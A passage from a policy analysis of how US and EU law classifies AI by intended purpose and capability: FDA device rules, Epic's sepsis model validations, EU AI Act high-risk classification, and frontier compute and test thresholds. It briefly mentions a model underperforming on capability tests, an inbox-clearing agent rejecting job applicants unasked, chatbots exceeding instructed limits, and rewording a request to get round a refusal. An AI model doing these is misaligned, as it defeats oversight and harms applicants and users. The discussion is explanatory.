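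The wording of the law favoured Brain Products. One of the purposes that made a product a medical device under the directive then in force was the investigation of a physiological process, and the directive did not say that the investigation had to be medical. The Court nevertheless held that such a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. It mentioned sports equipment that measures how organs work, which would otherwise have needed certification for no good reason.

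The EU's current Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, wrote the requirement of a medical purpose into its definition of a medical device. Under the regulation, the intended purpose comes from the maker's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The US definition also lets officials consider a product's design and the circumstances of its sale. In 2025 the FDA treated WHOOP's measurement as almost enough on its own to show a medical purpose, while the EU Court had required a medical purpose in addition to the measurement.

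The European approach gives companies more certainty and keeps heart-rate monitors for joggers out of device law, but companies can more easily avoid that law by describing their products carefully. The American approach makes a false description less useful, but it leaves more to the regulator's judgment. For example, the FDA changed its treatment of blood pressure bands within six months without any new finding about their accuracy.

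### Software that advises doctors

The company could also sell software that passes the band's data to a doctor and recommends what to do. Congress excluded some of this software from the definition of a device in 2016, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. The software must meet four conditions, which the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from a sensor or laboratory instrument
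- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a treatment guideline
- it supports a health professional's decision with recommendations
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software

Officials can apply all four criteria without finding out how often the software's recommendations are right. The FDA says software that uses a lung patient's average daily step count to suggest follow-up options, such as an office visit or a scan, is not a device if the doctor can see how it reached its suggestions. The FDA does consider software a device if it uses a patient's daily heart rate and blood pressure from a wearable to predict a hospital stay for heart failure, because it gives a specific diagnostic output for an urgent decision. A program that predicts a heart attack within 24 hours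 is also a device, while one that estimates a patient's long-term risk from ordinary records may escape review.

The FDA's 2022 guidance drew criticism for adding conditions that the statute didn't contain, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the looser January 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option if only that option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Boubker (2026), in *Digital Health Policy*, covers this change and the wellness policy together as a relaxation of the rules for wearables and AI decision tools.

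The exception relies on doctors to check the software's accuracy. The FDA recommends that makers describe the data behind their software and the results of validation studies, so that a doctor can judge whether the recommendations suit a particular patient. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, so it keeps software for urgent decisions under device law. But even a doctor who has time to check a recommendation may not do so, and the FDA will not have checked the validation studies beforehand.

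European law is stricter about some of the same software. The FDA lists programs that warn doctors of drug interactions as examples of software that may fall outside the device rules. In *Snitem* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA and the court agree on the software's purpose but disagree about whether a doctor's supervision is enough protection.

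### What the FDA's public summaries leave out

If the band does need a 510(k), the FDA will publish a summary of the evidence, usually written by the company. These summaries often omit what a doctor would need to judge the product. In a 2025 paper in JAMA Health Forum, John Lin and colleagues reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2023. About 95% did not describe the demographics of the people in the tests, and nearly half did not describe the study's design. Only about a quarter gave a sensitivity figure, and fewer than 1% reported what happened to patients.

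Daniel Windecker and colleagues reported similar gaps in JAMA Network Open the same year, after examining 903 AI devices. The summaries of about 56% described a clinical performance study, and those of another 24% stated that none had been done. Of the devices with a study, fewer than a third had results by sex and fewer than a quarter by age group.

The full application is confidential, so the FDA may have seen evidence that the summary omits. Sensitivity also doesn't apply to some of the devices, such as those that sharpen images. But a hospital often can't find out from the public record whether a device works for elderly women. A competitor that uses the device as a predicate has to show comparable performance, but the figures for comparison may not be public.

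Monitoring has not shown how well most of the devices work. Lin and colleagues found reports of harm or malfunction for only 36 of the 691 devices, about 5%. The others may have worked well, or their errors may have gone unnoticed. In January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

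### Epic's sepsis alert

The best-documented dispute over a medical AI product's accuracy concerns an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to about 41% of the US inpatient market, released the alert in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it although the FDA had not cleared it. FDA guidance now treats software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a medical device, because the decision is urgent. Independent researchers tested the alert's accuracy, as a regulator might have required.

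Epic's main evidence was the model's AUC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC covers every possible cut-off, a company can't improve it by moving the cut-off. But a hospital can't work out from the AUC alone how many alerts will be false. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

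In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of a sepsis prediction model, using 38,455 stays by 27,697 adult patients at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the cut-off at a score of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, and these are the patients an early warning should help most.

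Epic and the Michigan researchers had evaluated the tool differently. Epic had identified sepsis from hospital billing codes and dated its start from when a clinician intervened, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

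Epic disputed the study and argued for a higher cut-off, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.63.

Later tests supported the Michigan result. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent skill came from doctors who already suspected an infection. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when given only data from before patients had tests or treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. Patel and colleagues combined three studies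 covering more than 920,000 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.65. Results at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so even a sound test at one hospital would not have predicted how well the model worked at another.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. This version was trained on a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, and hospitals can adapt it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four US health systems. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported its figures. But at cut-offs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis, because so few patients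 have it.

The four systems had all adapted the model to their own data, and doctors were already receiving its alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics that researchers then count as signs of sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in sepsis rates after the version changed, which suggests that the effect was small. They also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up as many as 30% of sepsis cases at one site.

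A model's measured performance can depend heavily on what is counted. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports two evaluations of the same model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The usual method counts each stay once, using the patient's highest score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86. Judging each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62.

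| Test | Version | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 | – |
| University of Michigan, 2021 | 1 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Epic's own figures | 2 | 0.83–0.86 | – |
| Wong and colleagues, by hospital stay | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, by hospital stay | 2 | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, by prediction | 2 | 0.62 | 4% |

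The 4% figure means about 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward would experience. The hour-by-hour method also depends on arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window, and the gap is not always so wide. When Wong and colleagues judged individual predictions over a 12-hour window, they still found AUCs from 0.75 to 0.85. The Boston hospitals used the version without local adaptation, which may explain part of the difference.

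A 510(k) review might have caught the weakness of the first version, but only if the FDA had asked how Epic defined sepsis and its time of onset. If the FDA had accepted billing codes as the definition, the company could truthfully have reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and a competitor could later have used the alert as a predicate. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study reported poor results for the first version, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it, while 95 had moved to the second.

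### Chatbots that give device-like advice

A general chatbot can do much of what Epic's alert does if a user types in the patient's symptoms, even if its maker never mentioned sepsis. Gary Weissman and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a 2025 study in npj Digital Medicine. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3, two leading language models of 2024, medical scenarios about preventive care and emergencies, along with the FDA's criteria. They told the models to stay within the limits for software that is not a device.

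The models mostly stayed within the limits for preventive care, but in emergencies both readily gave specific advice on diagnosis and treatment. The FDA's criteria would class that advice as the output of a device, and some of it was suitable only for trained clinicians. The models have since been superseded, so the study is weak evidence of what a current chatbot would do with the same instructions. It is better evidence that a purpose limit written into a chatbot's instructions works only as well as the chatbot follows it, and that regulators need a performance test to find out how well it does.

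The FDA has no separate rule for general chatbots. In its 2026 guidance on decision support, it confirms that software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers, instead of health professionals, meets the definition of a device. Covington notes that the guidance has little else on consumer tools or AI, and none of its examples is a general chatbot. The FDA also lists older policies, including its wellness policy, under which it may choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk software for patients. In practice, a company that advertises a chatbot for diagnosing rashes is selling a device, while the status of a general assistant with a medical disclaimer is uncertain.

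The FDA could use its intended-use regulation against such a company. Under section 801.4, officials may consider a firm's knowledge that people use its product for a purpose it doesn't advertise. The regulation bars the FDA from inferring intended use from that knowledge alone, but only if the product is already a lawfully marketed device and the users are health care providers. That protection doesn't cover a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed and that patients use directly. The WHOOP letter also shows that the FDA can treat a disclaimer as insufficient. But unlike a blood pressure gauge, which has one obvious use, a chatbot isn't designed in a way that shows a particular medical purpose. In 2026, the FDA also loosened its policies on consumer health software.

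Even if the FDA classified a chatbot as a device, reviewing its performance would be difficult. The 510(k) route requires a predicate device with the same intended use, and no older device answers questions about every disease. The FDA would have to decide which uses to test, a problem that general-purpose systems raise in every field.

### Off-label use

Doctors may lawfully use an authorised device for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed, which is called off-label use. Congress did not give the FDA power over how doctors practise medicine, and a device that helps adults may well be the best available option for a sick child. But the evidence behind the authorisation covers only the stated use.

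Suppose the FDA clears AI software that moves suspicious brain scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The maker has tested whether urgent cases reach the radiologist sooner. After some months, a busy radiologist may begin to read unflagged scans less carefully, treating the software as if it could rule out a stroke. The company declared the intended use accurately and its test results are correct, but nobody has tested whether the software can rule out a stroke.

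Knowing about this use doesn't by itself make the company responsible for it. But if its sales staff encourage hospitals to rely on the software this way, the FDA can treat the new use as an intended use and demand evidence for it. The agency's best proof would be emails, sales scripts and training slides, as in a case about a misdeclared purpose. If the company doesn't promote the use, hospitals are in the best position to notice missed strokes, because they can compare the cases the software didn't flag with the patients later found to have had strokes.

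## Deciding the purpose of a general-purpose system

The EU's AI Act has the same difficulty with chatbots as the FDA does, but across many more fields, because most of the Act's duties apply to systems with particular purposes. In May 2026 the European Commission published a draft that would treat an assistant sold for everything as sold for the risky uses too, unless the company has clearly ruled them out.

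### How the AI Act sorts systems

Apart from its bans, the Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of systems it calls high-risk. They must manage each system's risks, document how it works, make it suitably accurate and let people oversee it.

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. An AI medical device can qualify this way. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. This list is closed, and the Commission can change it only through a formal legal act.

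*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes these classes as the product of an abstract risk assessment by the EU legislator and the Commission. A particular program can be classified without measuring its risk. A program for ranking job applicants is high-risk however well it works, and its accuracy matters only afterwards, when the provider has to meet the duties.

Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. Like the definition in EU medical device law, it doesn't mention the product's design.

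Under the Act, reasonably foreseeable misuse adds to the duties of a provider whose system is already high-risk, but it does not make a system high-risk. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as a use outside the intended purpose that the provider could expect from ordinary human behaviour. Suppose a company sells a grammar checker and can foresee that some teachers will grade essays with it. Grading is on the Annex III list, but the company doesn't intend it, so the grammar checker is not high-risk and the company need not assess the danger of unfair grades. If the company sold an essay-grading program instead, that program would be high-risk, and the company would also have to consider how schools might misuse it.

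Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if the system does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares for an assessment. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The provider decides whether a system qualifies, but it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission proposed to abolish the registration requirement, but the Parliament and the Council refused.

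### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The duties for Annex III uses begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for products under Annex I begin on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 (text reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The main reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had wanted the duties to start when the standards were ready, but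 the legislators chose fixed dates, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation.

Officials could say which uses were on the list long before anyone had agreed how a provider should prove its system was accurate enough. But the guidance on purpose was also late. The Commission's guidelines on classification were due by 2 February 2026, and it published a draft on 19 May.

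The duties will not apply to a system already on sale when they begin unless its provider later changes its design significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Most office assistants change before long, and providers and regulators will probably argue over whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change.

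### Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft guidelines

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) deal with purpose in five paragraphs. Paragraph 10 restates the two definitions. Under paragraph 11, providers should describe every use they intend and what the system can do, without ambiguity. Paragraph 13 makes the provider responsible for the first assessment, supervised by market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules. Under paragraph 14, other companies can take on a provider's duties by changing a system or its purpose.

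Under paragraph 12, an official determines the intended purpose of a general-purpose system by reading all of the provider's instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documents. If these present the system as suitable for all sorts of work and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes it high-risk.

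Prohibiting a use in the terms of service does not protect a provider whose examples or marketing promote that use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. This prevents the simplest kind of misdeclared purpose, in which a provider prohibits a use in its terms while selling the system for it. The FDA took a similar view of WHOOP's disclaimers, but it relied partly on the product's design, while the Commission relies mainly on the provider's own words.

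*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads paragraph 12 as setting a default, and expects general-purpose systems to count as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) calls this in effect a presumption, and notes that many providers advertise their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions.

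DLA Piper also argues that the user defines the purpose of such a system, because the user chooses what to do with it. This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the use the provider intends. The user's choice matters under a different article, as the example below shows.

### Capability inside the purpose test

Under paragraph 12, a broadly marketed system is high-risk in particular where the high-risk uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities". An official applying a purpose-based rule therefore has to consider what the system can do.

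The official only needs to know whether the assistant can rank job applicants at all, and an inspector can find out in a few minutes by pasting in ten CVs and asking it to rank them. How well it ranks them makes no difference, so nobody has to settle the disputes over samples and right answers that come with measuring accuracy.

As under a capability threshold, the provider has an incentive to make the system look less able than it is. It could train the assistant to refuse any request to rank applicants, but a recruiter might still get a ranking by asking for a table showing how closely each CV matches the job description, sorted from best to worst. The Commission hasn't said whether a use is still "feasible" when the system refuses the obvious request but grants a reworded one. Deciding this would be similar to deciding whether a chatbot's safeguards against sexual deepfakes are adequate,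 and would require the same kind of testing.

A software update can also widen the purpose. Suppose a new version of the assistant can process video recordings of interviews, and the assistant is still advertised for help with "any office task". Scoring interviews then becomes feasible, though nobody at the company decided to sell the assistant for that use.

Being capable of a high-risk use does not by itself make a system high-risk. In a footnote to its chapter on Annex III, the European Commission considers software for choosing between business tenders. Some tenders come from self-employed people, so the software could theoretically be used to select self-employed people, which is a listed use. That alone does not make it high-risk.

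A provider could challenge paragraph 12 in court. The Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a company that says nothing about hiring could argue that hiring is not an intended purpose. The Commission's wording also narrows the Act's distinction between intended and foreseeable uses. This argument seems weak for a company that advertises "any office task", since ranking applicants is an office task. It would be stronger for a company that lists 20 uses, none of them in Annex III, and forgets to prohibit others.

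The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. It does not seem to have appeared by early December.

### An office assistant that ranks job applicants

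Suppose a software vendor sells an assistant "for any office task". A recruiter at a logistics firm uploads 300 CVs and a job description, asks it for the ten best applicants, and invites those ten to interview.

Ranking job applicants is an Annex III use, listed under recruitment. The Commission gives the example of a tool that produces a list such as "top 5 candidates" for recruiters, who can overrule it. The tool is still high-risk, because in the Commission's view human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. The exemption doesn't apply either, because judging people's suitability from their personal data is profiling.

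The same recruiter might give the assistant several other jobs that week. The Commission's examples describe separate systems, each built for one task, and put them in different classes:

| Task | Class in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Ranking or scoring applicants | High-risk |
| Writing a job description and choosing the required qualifications | High-risk |
| Writing a job description from the recruiter's own list of qualifications | Exempt |
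| Organising the details from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Scheduling interviews | Exempt |
| Helping an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy | Not on the list |

A general assistant does all six with the same software. If any of its intended purposes is on the list and not exempt, the whole system is high-risk.

The provider carries most of the duties, so it matters which company counts as the provider. Under Article 25 (amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page), another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system "which has not been classified as high-risk" so that the system becomes high-risk. The last condition could apply to the logistics firm, depending on what the vendor did.

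If the vendor set no limits on how its assistant could be used, the assistant was already high-risk when it went on sale. The vendor is the provider, and the logistics firm is a deployer with lighter duties, such as overseeing the system and telling applicants about it. The result is the same if the vendor's terms forbade hiring decisions but its sales staff showed the assistant ranking CVs.

If the vendor excluded hiring throughout its materials, the assistant was not high-risk until the logistics firm changed its purpose, which makes the firm the provider. The firm must now produce technical documents for a system it didn't build and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The Omnibus obliges the original provider to help by handing over documents, disclosing known failures and giving access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into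 a high-risk one. A careful vendor will have specified this, so the logistics firm must meet the requirements without that help. It would be sensible for the firm to stop using the assistant for hiring or to buy a product made for recruitment.

The rule thus gives a vendor a strong reason to genuinely exclude hiring from its system's permitted uses. The vendor can instead keep customers who use the system for hiring and accept a provider's duties. A vendor that wants those sales without the duties has to rely on customers discovering on their own that the system can be used for hiring.

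Article 25 leaves a gap because the vendor makes the first classification of its own assistant. If the vendor wrongly decides that the assistant is not high-risk and the logistics firm then uses it to rank applicants, the assistant "has not been classified as high-risk". On a literal reading, the firm therefore becomes the provider, and the vendor benefits from its own mistake. It makes more sense to ask how the vendor should have classified the assistant. Authorities can correct a wrong classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

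It is also unclear how much a system must be used for a new task before its purpose counts as changed. If the firm tells all its recruiters to rank applicants with the assistant and saves a standard prompt for them, it has plainly given the system a new purpose. It is harder to say whether the purpose has changed if one recruiter tries this once.

### The evidence in the assistant case

An inspector could settle most of this without measuring how well the assistant ranks people. The inspector needs the vendor's sales presentations, the product's templates and example prompts, the customer stories on the vendor's website, and the emails between its sales staff and the logistics firm. A template called "shortlist candidates" would be close to decisive. The vendor can take down web pages after a complaint, but customers usually keep copies of the sales presentations.

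The inspector needs the logistics firm's instructions to recruiters, the saved prompts and the record of who was invited. The firm might say that its recruiters read every CV and only glanced at the ranking. Under the Commission's reading, a ranking need only appreciably influence the decision to count. Even if the ten people invited were the top ten in the ranking, that doesn't prove influence, since careful recruiters might have picked the same people. But the firm's defence fails if its records show that nobody opened the other 290 CVs.

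Two authorities may have to examine these facts. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, alone supervises providers whose assistant runs on a model they developed themselves, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and the courts. It can enter the vendor's offices in the EU, copy records and question staff. The logistics firm answers to its national authority, which can ask the AI Office to examine the vendor and must be told within four months whether it will. The AI Office could decide that the vendor's exclusion of hiring was real while the national authority decides that it was a sham, and then neither company would be treated as the provider. If the vendor had built its assistant on another company's model, the national authority would generally deal with both companies.

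Outsiders have much less information. A company that claims an exemption for a listed use has to register it, so a journalist or trade union can see the claim and question it. But a vendor that denies its system has any listed purpose registers nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether the denial is justified. They also can't tell whether an employer that posts no audit under New York's hiring law is justified in not posting one.

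### The argument that purpose cannot classify these systems

Some critics think the Commission is trying to repair an approach that can't work. In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, Claire Boine and David Rolnick argue that rules based on intended purpose do not fit systems that have none. A regulator who tries to apply them anyway seems to have two poor choices. The regulator can decide that an assistant has no particular purpose, in which case it is never high-risk, no matter how many employers use it to rank job applicants. If the regulator instead decides that it has every purpose, it is always high-risk, and a company that sells it mainly for writing emails must do the same paperwork as one that sells a system for screening asylum seekers.

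Paragraph 12 takes the second choice, but a provider can avoid it by excluding uses to narrow the purpose. Defenders of the Act can also reply that the logistics firm knew precisely what it was doing with the CVs. A general-purpose system has no single purpose when it leaves the vendor, but each use has one, and Article 25 moves the duties to whoever supplies the purpose. This answers the claim that nobody can identify a purpose. But the firm doesn't know the system, and the Omnibus excuses a careful vendor from explaining it.

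AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, weaken the reply. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises their providers to ask what deployers will use the agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. On this view, the agent's technical design doesn't affect its risk class. The Commission says it will judge linked agents together if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose, so a firm can't avoid high-risk classification by having one agent read CVs and another sort them.

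Judging a system by its intended purpose works when somebody has asked an agent to fill a vacancy. But suppose a manager tells an agent to clear an overfull inbox, and the agent finds 40 job applications there and sends polite refusals to the weakest 30. Those applicants have lost their chance at the job, even though the manager didn't ask the agent to select applicants and the vendor may have excluded hiring in all its documents. The employer and the vendor could both truthfully say they never intended this, and an inspector would find nothing in the documents to contradict them.

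Some harms also don't depend on any listed use. A model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever its maker intended it for. The Act deals with this by regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, separately from the systems companies build on them.

Another remedy would be to write separate rules for task-specific and general-purpose AI. A program that only reads X-rays has a purpose to declare and a test to pass, so the usual rules suit it. Legislators could then design duties for general-purpose systems without assuming that these have a purpose. The line would be hard to draw, however, because many task-specific products are now a general model with a set of instructions and a new name. A vendor could move its product to whichever side had the lighter duties by adding or removing the instructions, and inspectors would again have to work out what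 the company meant to sell.

### Managing the risks of multifunctional AI

Coglianese and Crum would rely less on classifying systems. They think AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits, so they prefer the management-based rules they call leashes.

The vendor of the office assistant would have to work out what customers are likely to do with it, test the riskier uses, watch what happens after sale and revise its precautions. If the vendor found that many customers were using the assistant to rank applicants, it would have to respond, even if it never intended that use. The duty would also cover the inbox agent, since a careful vendor should ask what its agent might do with other people's messages.

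Their doubts about performance standards are strongest for a product like this. A score for summarising minutes would not measure how fairly the assistant ranks job applicants. Regulators would need a separate test for each use, and for hiring they would again have no correct answers to test against.

A vendor can also fake risk management. It decides which risks to look for, and it may prefer not to look at hiring if its best customers use the product for that. A plan that omits the main risk can satisfy an inspector who knows less about the product than the vendor does. With cloud software, the vendor's servers process every request, so an inspector could compare the plan with a sample of actual use. But business customers often insist that the vendor must not read their data, and a vendor could cite that promise as its reason for not knowing how they use the product.

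Although the AI Act sorts systems into risk classes, it already relies partly on management-based regulation. Providers of high-risk systems must have a risk management process and a quality management system. The first official standard for the high-risk rules covers quality management, which may mean that officials find it easier to agree on good procedures than on good scores, though a single standard is weak evidence for that.

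Management-based rules also need a criterion for whom they cover. If every maker of a general-purpose system had to keep a full risk plan, the maker of a student's homework chatbot would carry the same burden as the makers of the largest assistants. If the law covered only makers whose systems serve risky purposes, officials would again face the problem raised by paragraph 12. The other option is to cover the makers of the most capable systems, which requires someone to measure capability.

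## Capability thresholds for frontier models

Lawmakers who want to cover only the most capable AI models need a way to identify them. They have used the amount of computing used in training, test results, and officials' judgment. The developer of a model that crosses the threshold takes on extra duties, from publishing a safety plan to getting a licence. In June 2026 the US government relied on officials' judgment, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switched off its two most capable models within hours.

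### Training compute in the EU and California

Training compute is the total number of simple calculations, called floating-point operations, that chips perform to train a model. Developers can roughly estimate it by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform in a second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the seconds of training. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the model over the EU's threshold but under California's.

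| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Company size | Makes no difference | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, send the state summaries of the risks from internal use |
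| Who does the counting | The developer | The developer |

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, nor the EU AI Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The EU's legal criterion is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model above the training-compute threshold is presumed to meet this criterion, but its developer may argue that it is an exception. The Commission may also add a model that falls below the threshold.

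Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research shows models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, used the same figure, which the bill's supporters meant as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

Developers have since found other ways to improve their models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. This reasoning uses computing power after training, so it doesn't count towards the threshold. The smaller o1-mini almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, yet it was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a team of dozens or hundreds of small models is safer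 than one large model just because each small one took less training.

It is also unclear which compute should count toward a threshold. The first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, once took about 99% of the compute, but by mid-2025 industry observers estimated that later stages took 10% to 20%. The EU counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, while California's definition includes later adjustments to the model but does not mention artificial data. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, or an experiment that brought no improvement. A developer near the threshold can count in whatever way keeps it below, so regulators might have to audit training records.

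Compute still has one advantage over a test score because a model can't lower the figure by underperforming, whether by accident or design. A developer budgets for compute months ahead and leaves records of chip purchases and cloud bills. A company could reduce the reported figure by 10% by arguing about definitions, but it would struggle to hide nine-tenths of a training run. Regulatory duties can also begin before the model exists. In the EU, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

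As chips get cheaper, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, and regulators spend their time on models that no longer stand out. California exempts small companies from its heaviest duties through a revenue condition, and a state department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Tests can measure a danger more directly. OpenAI sets thresholds for its own models in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

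OpenAI sets its own risk thresholds, runs the tests and decides what to do when a model reaches one. Its model Astra was the first to reach its highest cybersecurity risk threshold, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and OpenAI still released it.

A law that used capability tests to decide whom it covers would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies mostly on developers to find them. They add that abilities are hardest to determine during training, when some of the dangers may first appear.

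On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

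It is hard to prepare a model for a classified test, so the test is protected from the kind of answer leaks that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable. But a developer that disagrees with the result can't check the questions for mistakes.

### The order of 12 June

In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but gave it only to selected organisations, because hackers might exploit the software flaws it was so good at finding. On 9 June it released two successors. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went on general sale. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

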